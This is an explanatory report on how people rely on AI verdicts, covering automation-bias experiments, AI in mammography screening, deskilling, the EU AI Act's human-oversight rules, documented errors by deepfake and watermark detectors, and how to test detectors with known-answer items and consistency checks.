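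People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, or 38%. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have answered incorrectly in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. The ratio $c/d$ was therefore about 2.1, but because the model was wrong a quarter of the time, they needed a ratio of 3 to match its accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, they corrected about nine wrong answers and replaced about 13 right answers with wrong ones.

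In 40 of the 72 repairs, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. A reviewer of authenticity verdicts can rarely question a detector like this, because most detectors return only a score or a label.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy (73%) was not significantly higher than the others' (69%) in statistical terms. Telling people they could earn a bonus for a good questioning strategy made no detectable difference.

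The second experiment bears on the advice to check context. Participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. An editor who has just read "98% fake" may show the same bias when looking into a photographer's history, and count a missing website or a new account as proof.

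It is therefore safer for the reviewer to collect the facts about source and context, and write down what they point to, before seeing the verdict. Recchia and colleagues mention delaying the machine's prediction as one of several remedies that earlier researchers have proposed. The delay also matters mathematically, because multiplying the likelihood ratios of the verdict and the context is correct only if one does not influence the other. A reviewer who reads the context in light of the verdict counts the verdict twice.

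### How people follow a deepfake detector

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, ran an experiment close to relying on authenticity verdicts in practice. They recruited 400 people in the United States and used the answers of 390. Each participant judged two sets of 32 faces, half of them synthetic, and saw a detector's verdict with every face. The researchers said the detector for one set wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%.

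The researchers assigned the verdicts without using a detector. They made them right for exactly half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones, so the verdicts contained no information. Averaged over all conditions, participants still called a face synthetic 58% of the time when the verdict was "synthetic" and 29% when it was "real". Both groups of faces had the same mix of real and synthetic, so the label itself doubled the rate.

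Participants followed "synthetic" verdicts in 58% of cases on average, whether the detector's stated false positive rate was 3% or 30%. The rate should have mattered a great deal, because if two detectors catch the same share of fakes, a "synthetic" verdict from the one with 3% false positives has ten times the likelihood ratio of a verdict from the one with 30%.

That average combines two opposite results. Participants who had read nothing about the dangers of deepfakes followed the supposedly better detector more often (59% against 53%). Those who had first read about a fake kidnapping and cyberbullying followed it less often (57% against 63%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sense of danger makes people prefer a detector that errs on the side of caution. This explanation is weak because the reading did not raise participants' own ratings of the risk.

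People accepted "real" verdicts more readily, in about 71% of cases. They accepted them slightly more often from the detector with 30% false positives, perhaps because they assumed that a detector that flags so much would miss little. That can be a sensible guess about a detector's threshold, but nobody had told them how many fakes either detector missed. When a vendor publishes only one of the two error rates, people are likely to guess the other.

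People's reported trust in the two detectors did not predict who followed the verdicts. Trust averaged 3.75 and 3.62 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint. A reviewer who claims to be skeptical of the software may still follow it, and an organization can find out only by comparing the reviewer's decisions with and without the verdict.

### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues advise giving each case to a person or a machine. Developers and hospitals have tried something similar in breast screening, where most European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. They have tried three ways of replacing some of those readings.

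| Arrangement | Who reads | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | One radiologist and the AI, with arbitration where needed | Retrospective study of 50,000 women |
| AI as triage | One radiologist for most cases, two for those with the highest risk score | Randomized trial of about 106,000 women |
| AI as sole reader of some cases | The AI alone for clearly normal cases, at least one radiologist for the rest | Large study of a different arrangement |

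When the AI is the second reader, the radiologist can form an opinion without seeing the AI's, which removes the main opportunity for automation bias at that stage. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this on past cases from two British centers. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, sensitivity and specificity were no more than 5% lower than with two human readers, which was the margin the researchers had set. The Berlin company Vara received European certification for an independent second reader in October 2025.

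The best evidence concerns triage. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists or assessed first by an AI system. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. An early analysis found that using the AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

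Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results include interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
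| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so there may have been no reduction at all. What the trial did establish is that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than 20%, the limit that the researchers had chosen in advance, and it did so with far less work for radiologists.

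The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years.

MASAI had no group that used the AI alone, so it does not show what the radiologists contributed. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. The trial also used a single AI system and one type of mammography device, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Their experience matters because of how inexperienced readers behaved in Dratsch's experiment.

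In September 2026, Vara obtained an approval that The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes as the first of its kind in breast screening. If the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, it may report it as normal with no radiologist looking at it. All other images still go to at least one radiologist. Each country's screening guidelines determine whether a screening program may use this mode.

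The evidence for it is weaker than for triage. The Next Web notes that PRAIM, the study behind the certification, covered 463,094 women in Germany but tested AI as support for radiologists who read the images themselves. Those radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the higher detection rate with AI (6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it) could partly reflect which cases they chose.

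Vara has people supervise the AI's record instead of checking each case. Its software tracks equipment changes and the rates of cancers found and women called back at every site, and returns a site to full human reading if these go outside set limits.

This last arrangement carries over best to authenticity verdicts. A second reader or an arbitrator is useful in radiology because they can see a tumor in the breast image. If a detector and an editor disagree about a faint statistical trace, a third person can't settle the disagreement by looking. Sending the riskiest items to two reviewers has the same weakness when neither can perceive the signal. It would make more sense to send those items to someone who investigates where they came from. The machine's other verdicts could stand without a token human check, as long as known-answer tests on similar material show that its errors are rare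 enough for the purpose.

### Loss of skill

Keeping people in reserve assumes that they will still be able to do the work when the machine fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centers had begun using AI to point out polyps during some bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

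The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only about three months on each side. But the study did not randomly assign which examinations used AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The study shows only that doctors may lose a skill quickly.

Young professionals may never acquire the skill. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna asks for particular care in preparing residents. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that residents sometimes became more confident in a reading after seeing the AI's output, without changing the reading itself. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment, not that they had found anything new in the image.

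Reviewers could lose the habit of phoning sources, tracing originals and asking whether a scene makes sense, because a quick verdict makes these checks feel unnecessary. They have no comparable skill to lose with watermarks they could never see. An organization that wants to preserve its reviewers' checking skills could have them handle a share of its cases without a verdict.

### Does a human in the loop make a verdict safe?

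Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

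Some authenticity verdicts fall under this rule. In its guidance on *Law Enforcement*, the Commission classifies software that police use to detect manipulated images, recordings or videos, including deepfakes, as high-risk. The category depends on the use, so the same detector in a newsroom would not be high-risk on this ground. Software that matches the marks on a bullet to a database is also excluded, because the Commission regards that as searching files, not judging the reliability of evidence.

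The EU has postponed the duties until December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields, including law enforcement, and until August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Critics doubt that the requirement will achieve much. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. Proving that a person was biased requires a pattern over many decisions, as well as the correct answers, which are often missing. The Act also places the duty explicitly on the company that makes the system, although the organization that uses it controls workload, training and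 time pressure, which also cause the bias.

The experiments also suggest that knowing a system is unreliable does little to stop people from following its wrong advice. Clinicians who knew this still followed such advice, and Zhou's participants followed "synthetic" verdicts equally often on average whether they had heard that the false positive rate was 3% or 30%.

The Act demands more than awareness for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Before anyone acts on an identification, such as a face match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, though national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. Reviewers can compare two faces themselves, but if a verdict rested on an invisible signal, their confirmations would add no evidence.

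Defenders of the requirement can reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a glance from a human isn't enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this obliges companies to find out whether their measures work. Oversight also serves purposes besides accuracy. A person whose video the police have declared fake needs someone who can listen to an explanation, accept the original file as evidence and answer for the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred some human mistakes to gradually handing decisions over to machines.

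This is a good reply, and it fits what people can do. They don't need to see the signal to understand a detector's limits, refuse to use it on unsuitable material or shut it down when its error rate rises. But the reply doesn't protect an organization that has a reviewer approve each verdict and then cites the approval as a safeguard. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision under European data protection law if the later human decision relies decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under that law.

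## How wrong verdicts are noticed

A wrong verdict about an invisible signal looks exactly like a right one, so rereading it doesn't reveal the error. People have exposed a number of these errors by comparing the verdict with something else, such as an earlier answer, a file they had made themselves or another agency's findings. Several were exposed in 2026, in widely used tools.

### One image, three answers

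In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Reporters uploaded both pictures to Gemini, along with a cropped copy of the White House version, and asked whether SynthID detected Google's AI. Gemini replied that Google's AI had likely made or modified the White House picture, and the reporters published a story saying so.

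The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored Photo* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson then could not reproduce the result and asked whether the reporters could. In their second test, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the picture authentic and described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", so it may have mixed up the two versions. In the third, it said that, according to SynthID, the image was not made with Google's AI.

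The answer "authentic" was clearly wrong. Noem's picture showed a composed face, Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been there and said she was not crying, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. But this evidence does not show whether the picture contained Google's watermark, because someone could have added the tears with another company's software. The other two answers contradict each other, so at least one was wrong, but outsiders could not tell which. Google never explained the discrepancy.

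If the spokesperson had not asked for a repeat, the first answer would probably have stood. The reporters already had good evidence that the picture was doctored, so a positive result gave them little reason to test it again.

Repeating a test can reveal a wrong verdict only if the output can vary. A detector that runs the same file through the same model normally returns the same score each time, whether or not the score is right. A chatbot's answer may change only because someone has already published a correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, counted 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims online. Most of the chatbots identified an AI-generated picture of an airliner's cabin window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, so the corrections depended on a person having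 already found the error.

### Files with known answers

A contradiction also led to the discovery of a more regular fault in Gemini. *Warning*, Schenk's analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes how Gemini first reported a SynthID watermark in a video and then, in later chats, reported none. Lead Stories then tested Gemini with files whose origins it knew. Schenk had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and animate it, and then took a photograph and a short video of a real person.

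In each of four chats, he uploaded a genuine or AI-made file, asked whether it had a watermark, then did the same with a file of the other kind. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file. It therefore reported watermarks in genuine photographs that followed AI-made ones and missed them in AI-made pictures that followed genuine ones. Colleagues got the same result with other files. Google told Lead Stories on July 16, 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

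An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed this fault. Someone who uploaded 50 watermarked pictures to a single chat would have seen 50 correct answers, even though 49 of them repeated the first. Someone who opened a new chat for each picture would not have seen the fault either. It showed up only when genuine and AI-made files shared a chat, which can easily happen when a fact-checker works through a batch. Testers therefore need to use files whose origin they already know, in mixed order, and run them the way people use the tool at work.

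Reuters journalists checked a claim by Meta using pictures whose origin they already knew. Meta says its detection tool can recognize pictures from its own generator, Muse Image, even after cropping, because each one contains an invisible watermark. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reports a test on 40 pictures that Reuters had generated. The tool recognized all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after the journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

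Forty pictures give only a rough estimate, so the true miss rate for crops like these could be between about 40% and 70%. Even at 40%, a negative result would be weak evidence.

Nobody would have noticed these misses in ordinary use, because a person who uploads a cropped picture and gets a negative result has nothing to compare it with. The wording of a result can make this worse. Google tells users on its help page that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. Further down the page, Google concedes that the watermark may not be detectable after many alterations.

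Other organizations have used the same method. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID's detector failed to recognize a photo of a Google-made image on a screen. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, summarizes the online publication Indicator's audit of whether social platforms label AI-made material. In March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled all the test images and videos from OpenAI's models, but the audit found significant gaps elsewhere.

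### Complaints from people whose work was flagged

Sometimes the person affected already knows the right answer. The journalist Georg Berg photographed four men in traditional Swiss dairymen's costumes and edited the picture in Adobe Lightroom. Gemini told him that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it. In *Novel Vulnerability Report* (February 2026), Berg offered Google the camera's original raw file and pointed to a signed record of his edits.

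Berg reports in *The original disappears* that Google's program for reporting AI vulnerabilities replied within a minute with "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". He thinks the reply was automated, and it mentioned other kinds of problem that had nothing to do with his photograph. This suggests that a complaint can reach a company without anyone there examining the file. Berg also concludes that Google accepts the false labeling of genuine work as a matter of policy, and heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) interprets the reply the same way, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

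Berg's explanation of the error is also doubtful. He thinks that careful editing left statistical patterns that SynthID mistook for signs of AI. This could happen with a detector that looks for unintended traces, but SynthID looks for a mark that Google adds on purpose. Berg noticed the problem while using Gemini to make AI variants of his photograph. If the fault that Lead Stories found in July already existed in February, Gemini may have repeated a result for one of those variants. Nobody has established this, but uploading the photograph to a fresh chat would have been a simple test.

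Politicians had more success in disputing verdicts. Full Fact (2026) investigated five images that politicians had shared and that Google's tool had described as "made or edited" with AI. Those who posted the images denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the verdicts were wrong.

A denial is weaker evidence than a raw file, and the person may be denying something slightly different from the verdict. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examines a picture that John Swinney of the Scottish National Party shared from a press call in Edinburgh. The writing on the signs was garbled in his version but clear in agency photographs of a very similar scene. When asked whether AI had been used, the party said it had edited the picture quickly to enhance a billboard and that the people in it were "100% real". Both statements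 could be true of a picture edited with AI.

A recording's date can show that a verdict of AI authorship is wrong. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians They're Supposed to Protect*, reports that several detectors have flagged electronic tracks from the 1980s as AI-made. Those tracks predate today's AI music generators, so they can serve as known-answer items for testing detectors. A musician who released a similar track last month has no such proof, and may lose income or a place on a streaming service before anyone looks into a complaint.

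### A wrong fingerprint match and a hidden function

Forensic examiners have made well-documented errors of the same kind. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators, and the FBI's software returned 20 similar prints from its database. An examiner matched one of them to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two more FBI examiners agreed.

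*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) traces how the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match came to light. In April 2004, Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by the match and arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, a court-appointed independent examiner also confirmed the match. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified the print as that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI soon withdrew the match.

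By then, four examiners had wrongly matched the print to Mayfield. The Inspector General found that Mayfield's prints were unusually similar to those of the man who matched better, and that the FBI's examiners had begun to see details in the blurred print from Madrid because they had already seen them in Mayfield's. The Spanish objection alone had not persuaded the FBI. If no better match had been found, the fourth examiner's opinion would probably have strengthened the case against Mayfield.

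An error in software can affect many cases without producing any such contradiction. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that calculates likelihood ratios for mixed DNA samples. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar et al., 2019) recounts that defense teams asked for an expert review for more than five years while laboratories used the program in over 1,300 criminal cases. A court allowed a review in 2016. The reviewer read the code and found an undisclosed function that could leave part of the DNA evidence out of the calculation.

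Matthews and colleagues then measured the function's effect on samples from the office's own validation study. It had dropped data in 104 of 439 samples and skewed results toward including people whose DNA was not in the sample. An analyst could hardly have noticed this in casework, because a likelihood ratio has no reference standard to check it against.

### Why missed fakes stay hidden

Each way of finding errors depends on somebody having a reason to act.

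| How people find the error | What it requires | Wrongly flagged genuine items | Missed fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | Someone investigates the item | Often | Only if someone is suspicious |
| Repeating the test | The output varies | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Known-answer items | Someone makes or collects them | Yes | Yes |
| Reading code or logs | The owner or a court grants access | Faults that affect many items | Faults that affect many items |
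| Complaint | The affected person learns of the verdict | Often | Only if the fake harms someone who recognizes it |
| Later outcome | Time, and an event that settles the matter | Sometimes | Sometimes, after the harm |

Someone whose genuine photograph is flagged as fake has a motive to object and often has the evidence. When a machine passes a fake, the person who made the fake has a reason to keep quiet, and other people believe it is genuine. Levy Armstrong could object to a false picture of herself, but a fake photograph of a flooded street with no recognizable person in it may have no victim who knows it is false.

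Complaints give a distorted picture of a detector's errors. Suppose the SaySee detector judges 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are fake. At the lower of its two thresholds, it wrongly flags 4,059 genuine images and misses 87 fakes. At the higher one, it wrongly flags 1,485 and misses 111. If a tenth of the people whose images are wrongly flagged complain, raising the threshold cuts complaints from about 400 to about 150, while the 24 additional missed fakes produce none. The higher threshold may be the better choice, but people can't tell from the number of complaints.

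Investigating passed items at random is an inefficient way to find missed fakes when fakes are rare. In the earlier newsroom example, where 1% of pictures are fake, only about one in 3,200 passed pictures is a fake, so an organization would have to trace the origins of thousands of pictures to find a single miss. Putting known fakes into the queue and counting how many get through takes far less work.

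### Seeding known-answer items into daily work

Airports already test luggage screeners by using software to insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The screener doesn't know which images have been altered. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the system records whether the screener caught it.

Seeding extra targets may also keep people alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered pictures for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who cannot perceive the signal at all won't get this benefit, but seeding can still test the machine and the system around it.

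Staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, prepare mock cases and submit them as ordinary work, so that examiners don't know they are being tested. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports on 376 fingerprints from 144 of these cases. The examiners made no false matches but did make other kinds of errors.

In the mock cases, when the person who left a print was in the database, the search listed them as a candidate only 41.7% of the time. Poor prints probably account for much of this. The laboratory could detect these failures only because it knew who had left each print. In a real case, an examiner who gets a list without the right person usually can't tell whether the search failed or the person was never in the database.

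A newsroom or an insurer could seed its own queue in much the same way. One employee makes fakes with current generators, collects genuine pictures from colleagues' phones, and records which are which in a separate list. The items then go through the same upload, compression and software as everything else. File names and dates should not reveal which items are tests, or reviewers will treat them differently. Someone must remove the test items before anyone publishes or acts on them, and a seeded scan should never enter a real patient's record.

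The genuine items should include difficult ones. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard (2026) that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause its detector to flag real images, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. A picture desk that covers wars needs to seed pictures like those, since the detector's record on sharp portraits would be weak evidence of how it handles war photographs.

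Even a few seeded items a day can reveal a sudden failure. Suppose a detector normally misses 3% of fakes, and the organization seeds 10 fakes a day and investigates whenever the detector misses at least three in a day. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once a year. If a software update raised the miss rate to 30%, the organization would have a 62% chance of noticing on the first day and a 94% chance within three days. A rise from 3% to 5% would take far longer to notice.

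### How many items a test needs

Showing that an error rate is low takes more items than people tend to expect. If a machine's true error rate is $p$ and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the test must be long enough that a machine with a rate of exactly 1% would get through it without an error at most 5% of the time:

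$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 items with no errors. Showing a rate below 5% takes 59 error-free items, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. For small rates, zero errors in $n$ items means an upper limit of about $3/n$. By the exact formula, Reuters' 40 uncropped pictures show only that Meta's tool misses less than about 7% of originals.

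A good machine can easily fail a test of this length. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 items without an error. After one error, the tester can't conclude that the rate is below 1%, though the error doesn't prove that it is above 1% either. A tester who wants to allow for an error or two can plan a longer test.

| Errors allowed | Items needed to show a rate below 1% |
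|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of test items in advance. Someone who adds items after each error until the results look good will approve bad machines more than 5% of the time.

These numbers apply to each kind of mistake separately, so a full test needs about 300 fakes to put an upper limit on the miss rate and about 300 genuine items to do the same for the false-positive rate. The items also have to be reasonably independent, so 300 crops of one picture would not be enough. The 376 prints in Houston do not prove a false-match rate below 1% either, because the examiners could make a false match only on prints they went on to compare with someone's.

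Limited access can also hinder testing. Google allows about 10 image checks per day in the Gemini app, so one account would need 30 days to check 300 pictures and 60 days for a full test. Google changed its tools in July and October 2026, so a test this slow could easily begin on one version and end on another.

### What to log

Google repeatedly asked The Intercept's reporters for the exact prompt that had produced the first answer. The reporters had not kept it, but they gave Google the files and enough information to search its own records for the query. With the prompt and the full chat, someone might have been able to reproduce the result or trace it to the chatbot.

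An organization should record each verdict, along with the exact file checked, the time, the score and threshold, and the software version if the tool shows it. If the tool is a chatbot, the organization should also keep the full conversation, including any other files in it. A copy from a website or messaging app can't replace the exact file, because compression may have changed it.

The record should also keep the tool's result separate from what a chatbot adds to it. Gemini, for example, correctly reported that Novak's golf picture was artificial, but then falsely claimed that a genuine original existed. A log containing only "Gemini: original taken in March 2024" would omit the correct result.

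Logs are most useful after someone finds a fault. When Lead Stories published its warning, a newsroom with complete records could have found and rechecked every file that came second or later in a Gemini chat. If it had kept only the verdicts, it would have had to doubt all of them. The vendor's logs can show more, including whether the watermark reader and the chatbot disagreed, but users depend on the vendor to check them. A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for access to those logs in the contract.

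### Appeals

An appeal can correct a false accusation only if the accused person knows about the accusation. A musician whose track disappears from recommendations without notice won't know to send the recording session as evidence. Notices to accused people should name the tool, give its result and explain what kind of evidence would count against that result.

The person hearing the appeal should look at that evidence instead of running the same tool again. For a photograph, it could be the raw file, the shots taken just before and after, or a signed editing history, and for a song, the separate tracks and earlier drafts. Many honest people will have none of these, particularly if they took the picture on a phone and deleted the rest, so a missing file alone should not be enough to confirm the flag.

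Successful appeals also give a minimum for the share of the machine's flags that are wrong. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 pictures, 200 people appeal, and 150 of them prove their pictures are genuine. At least 15% of the flags were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because some of the 800 who didn't appeal may not have known how to, or may not have thought it worth the trouble. The platform can estimate the true figure by investigating a random sample of the uncontested flags.

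Organizations need a separate channel for reports of missed fakes, open to people who did not upload the item. The woman in an altered picture, a photographer who recognizes their own work under someone else's edit, or a resident who knows the street never flooded may be able to show that the machine passed a fake. The organization can then add the item to its known-answer collection and retest the machine on it after every update.

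## Testing verdicts with consistency checks and a second machine

Known-answer items take work to make, and a collection of them never covers every kind of fake. But a person can sometimes prove a machine wrong without knowing the right answer. If a detector calls a photograph genuine and then calls an exact copy of the file fake, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

### Proving an error without the answer

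Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The tester looks for a rule of the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(y_1,\dots,y_n),$$

which means that whenever the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ stand in relation $P$, their true answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ must stand in relation $Q$. The tester then gives the machine inputs that satisfy $P$. If its answers don't satisfy $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester can't tell which. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, and nobody has to wait for the tournament to know it.

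Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and no person can say how a hard position should be rated. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the program's ratings across several rotations and reflections of each. The ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions (about 1,200) and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving the program eight times as much computation per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

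Testing random positions is an inefficient way to find rare mistakes, so the researchers also ran a targeted search, which repeatedly altered positions to make the inconsistency larger. Against a stronger setting of the program, this search found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. The gain was in serious failures, as random sampling found more of the smallest ones.

A forger can also run a targeted search, trying many versions of a fake until one passes the detector. If a tester re-saves a thousand ordinary pictures and the verdicts don't change, this suggests the detector is consistent on ordinary pictures, but it is little evidence that the detector would catch that forger's fakes.

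### Checks for authenticity verdicts

Many changes to a file, or to how someone submits it, can't affect whether AI made the picture, so each can be used to check whether the verdict stays consistent.

| What the tester changes | What a correct machine must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same file goes in twice | Return the same verdict |
| The file format or compression | Return the same verdict |
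| The files uploaded before it | Return the same verdict |
| The caption or surrounding text | Return the same verdict about the picture |
| The frame, by cropping | Call the whole picture at least partly AI-made if it says so of the crop |

The check on upload order would have exposed Gemini's habit of repeating its first answer even with files of unknown origin.

Submitting the same file twice can reveal a hidden breakdown. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three detectors, which together produce five scores that another program combines. On Apple computers, a software fault wiped out three of the five scores without an error message, and the system presented a verdict based on the other two as if it rested on all five. The same document got a 100% probability of being AI-made on one run and 2% on another. Repeating the test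 on a different computer is a stronger check than repeating it on the same one, because the fault was perfectly regular and could have produced the same wrong score every time on the same computer.

The system's combined verdict could also contradict its separate scores. When Singh and colleagues gave it a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth put the chance of AI at 2%, but the combined verdict was 99.85%. The combining program's training data had no missing scores, and the program happened to treat them as strong evidence of AI. Buyers of a combined system can check for this fault if the vendor shows them the separate scores.

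Re-saving a picture reveals more ordinary weaknesses. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports the balanced accuracy of five detectors on pictures saved at different JPEG qualities. A lower JPEG quality number means heavier compression. CuRe is the paper's own detector.

| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 | Minimum share of verdicts that changed |
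|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 2.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 16.6% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% | 14.5% |
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 9.9% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% | 8.7% |

The last column follows from the others. GAPL's accuracy can drop by 16.6 percentage points only if at least 16.6% of its verdicts change from right to wrong, counting real and fake pictures equally. Someone without labels would have seen those verdicts change and known that GAPL was unreliable on this material.

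The tester should use the formats that the pictures will pass through. *BIAS-ID* (2026) found that heavier JPEG compression lowered the scores of two detectors, AIDE and SPAI, which makes fakes look more genuine. A third detector, DRCT, reacted more to WebP, another common web format, and heavier compression raised its scores. A test that used only JPEG could have missed much of the change in DRCT's scores.

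A "fake" verdict on a crop should also apply to the whole picture, but a "genuine" verdict need not, because the crop may leave out the part that someone edited, and heavy cropping can destroy a watermark. If the crop only removes the social media post around a picture, however, the two verdicts should match. Yu and colleagues had 126 fakes in both forms. AIDE caught 12% of them in the original posts and 35% after cropping, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% in the posts and 34% after cropping. Each therefore changed its verdict on at least a fifth of the fakes.

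### Why a consistent machine can still be wrong

As with disagreements between human labelers, the number of contradictions gives only a minimum for the error rate. Suppose a machine judges every picture before and after re-saving, and the two verdicts differ for a share $d$ of the pictures. On a real-or-fake question, exactly one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong. If both verdicts are wrong for a further share $b$, the error rates before and after re-saving add up to

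$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2b.$$

If 12% of the verdicts change, the machine's average error rate over the two versions is at least 6%. It could be far higher, because the tester can't measure $b$. For example, a program that calls every file genuine passes all the checks in the first table even though it misses every fake.

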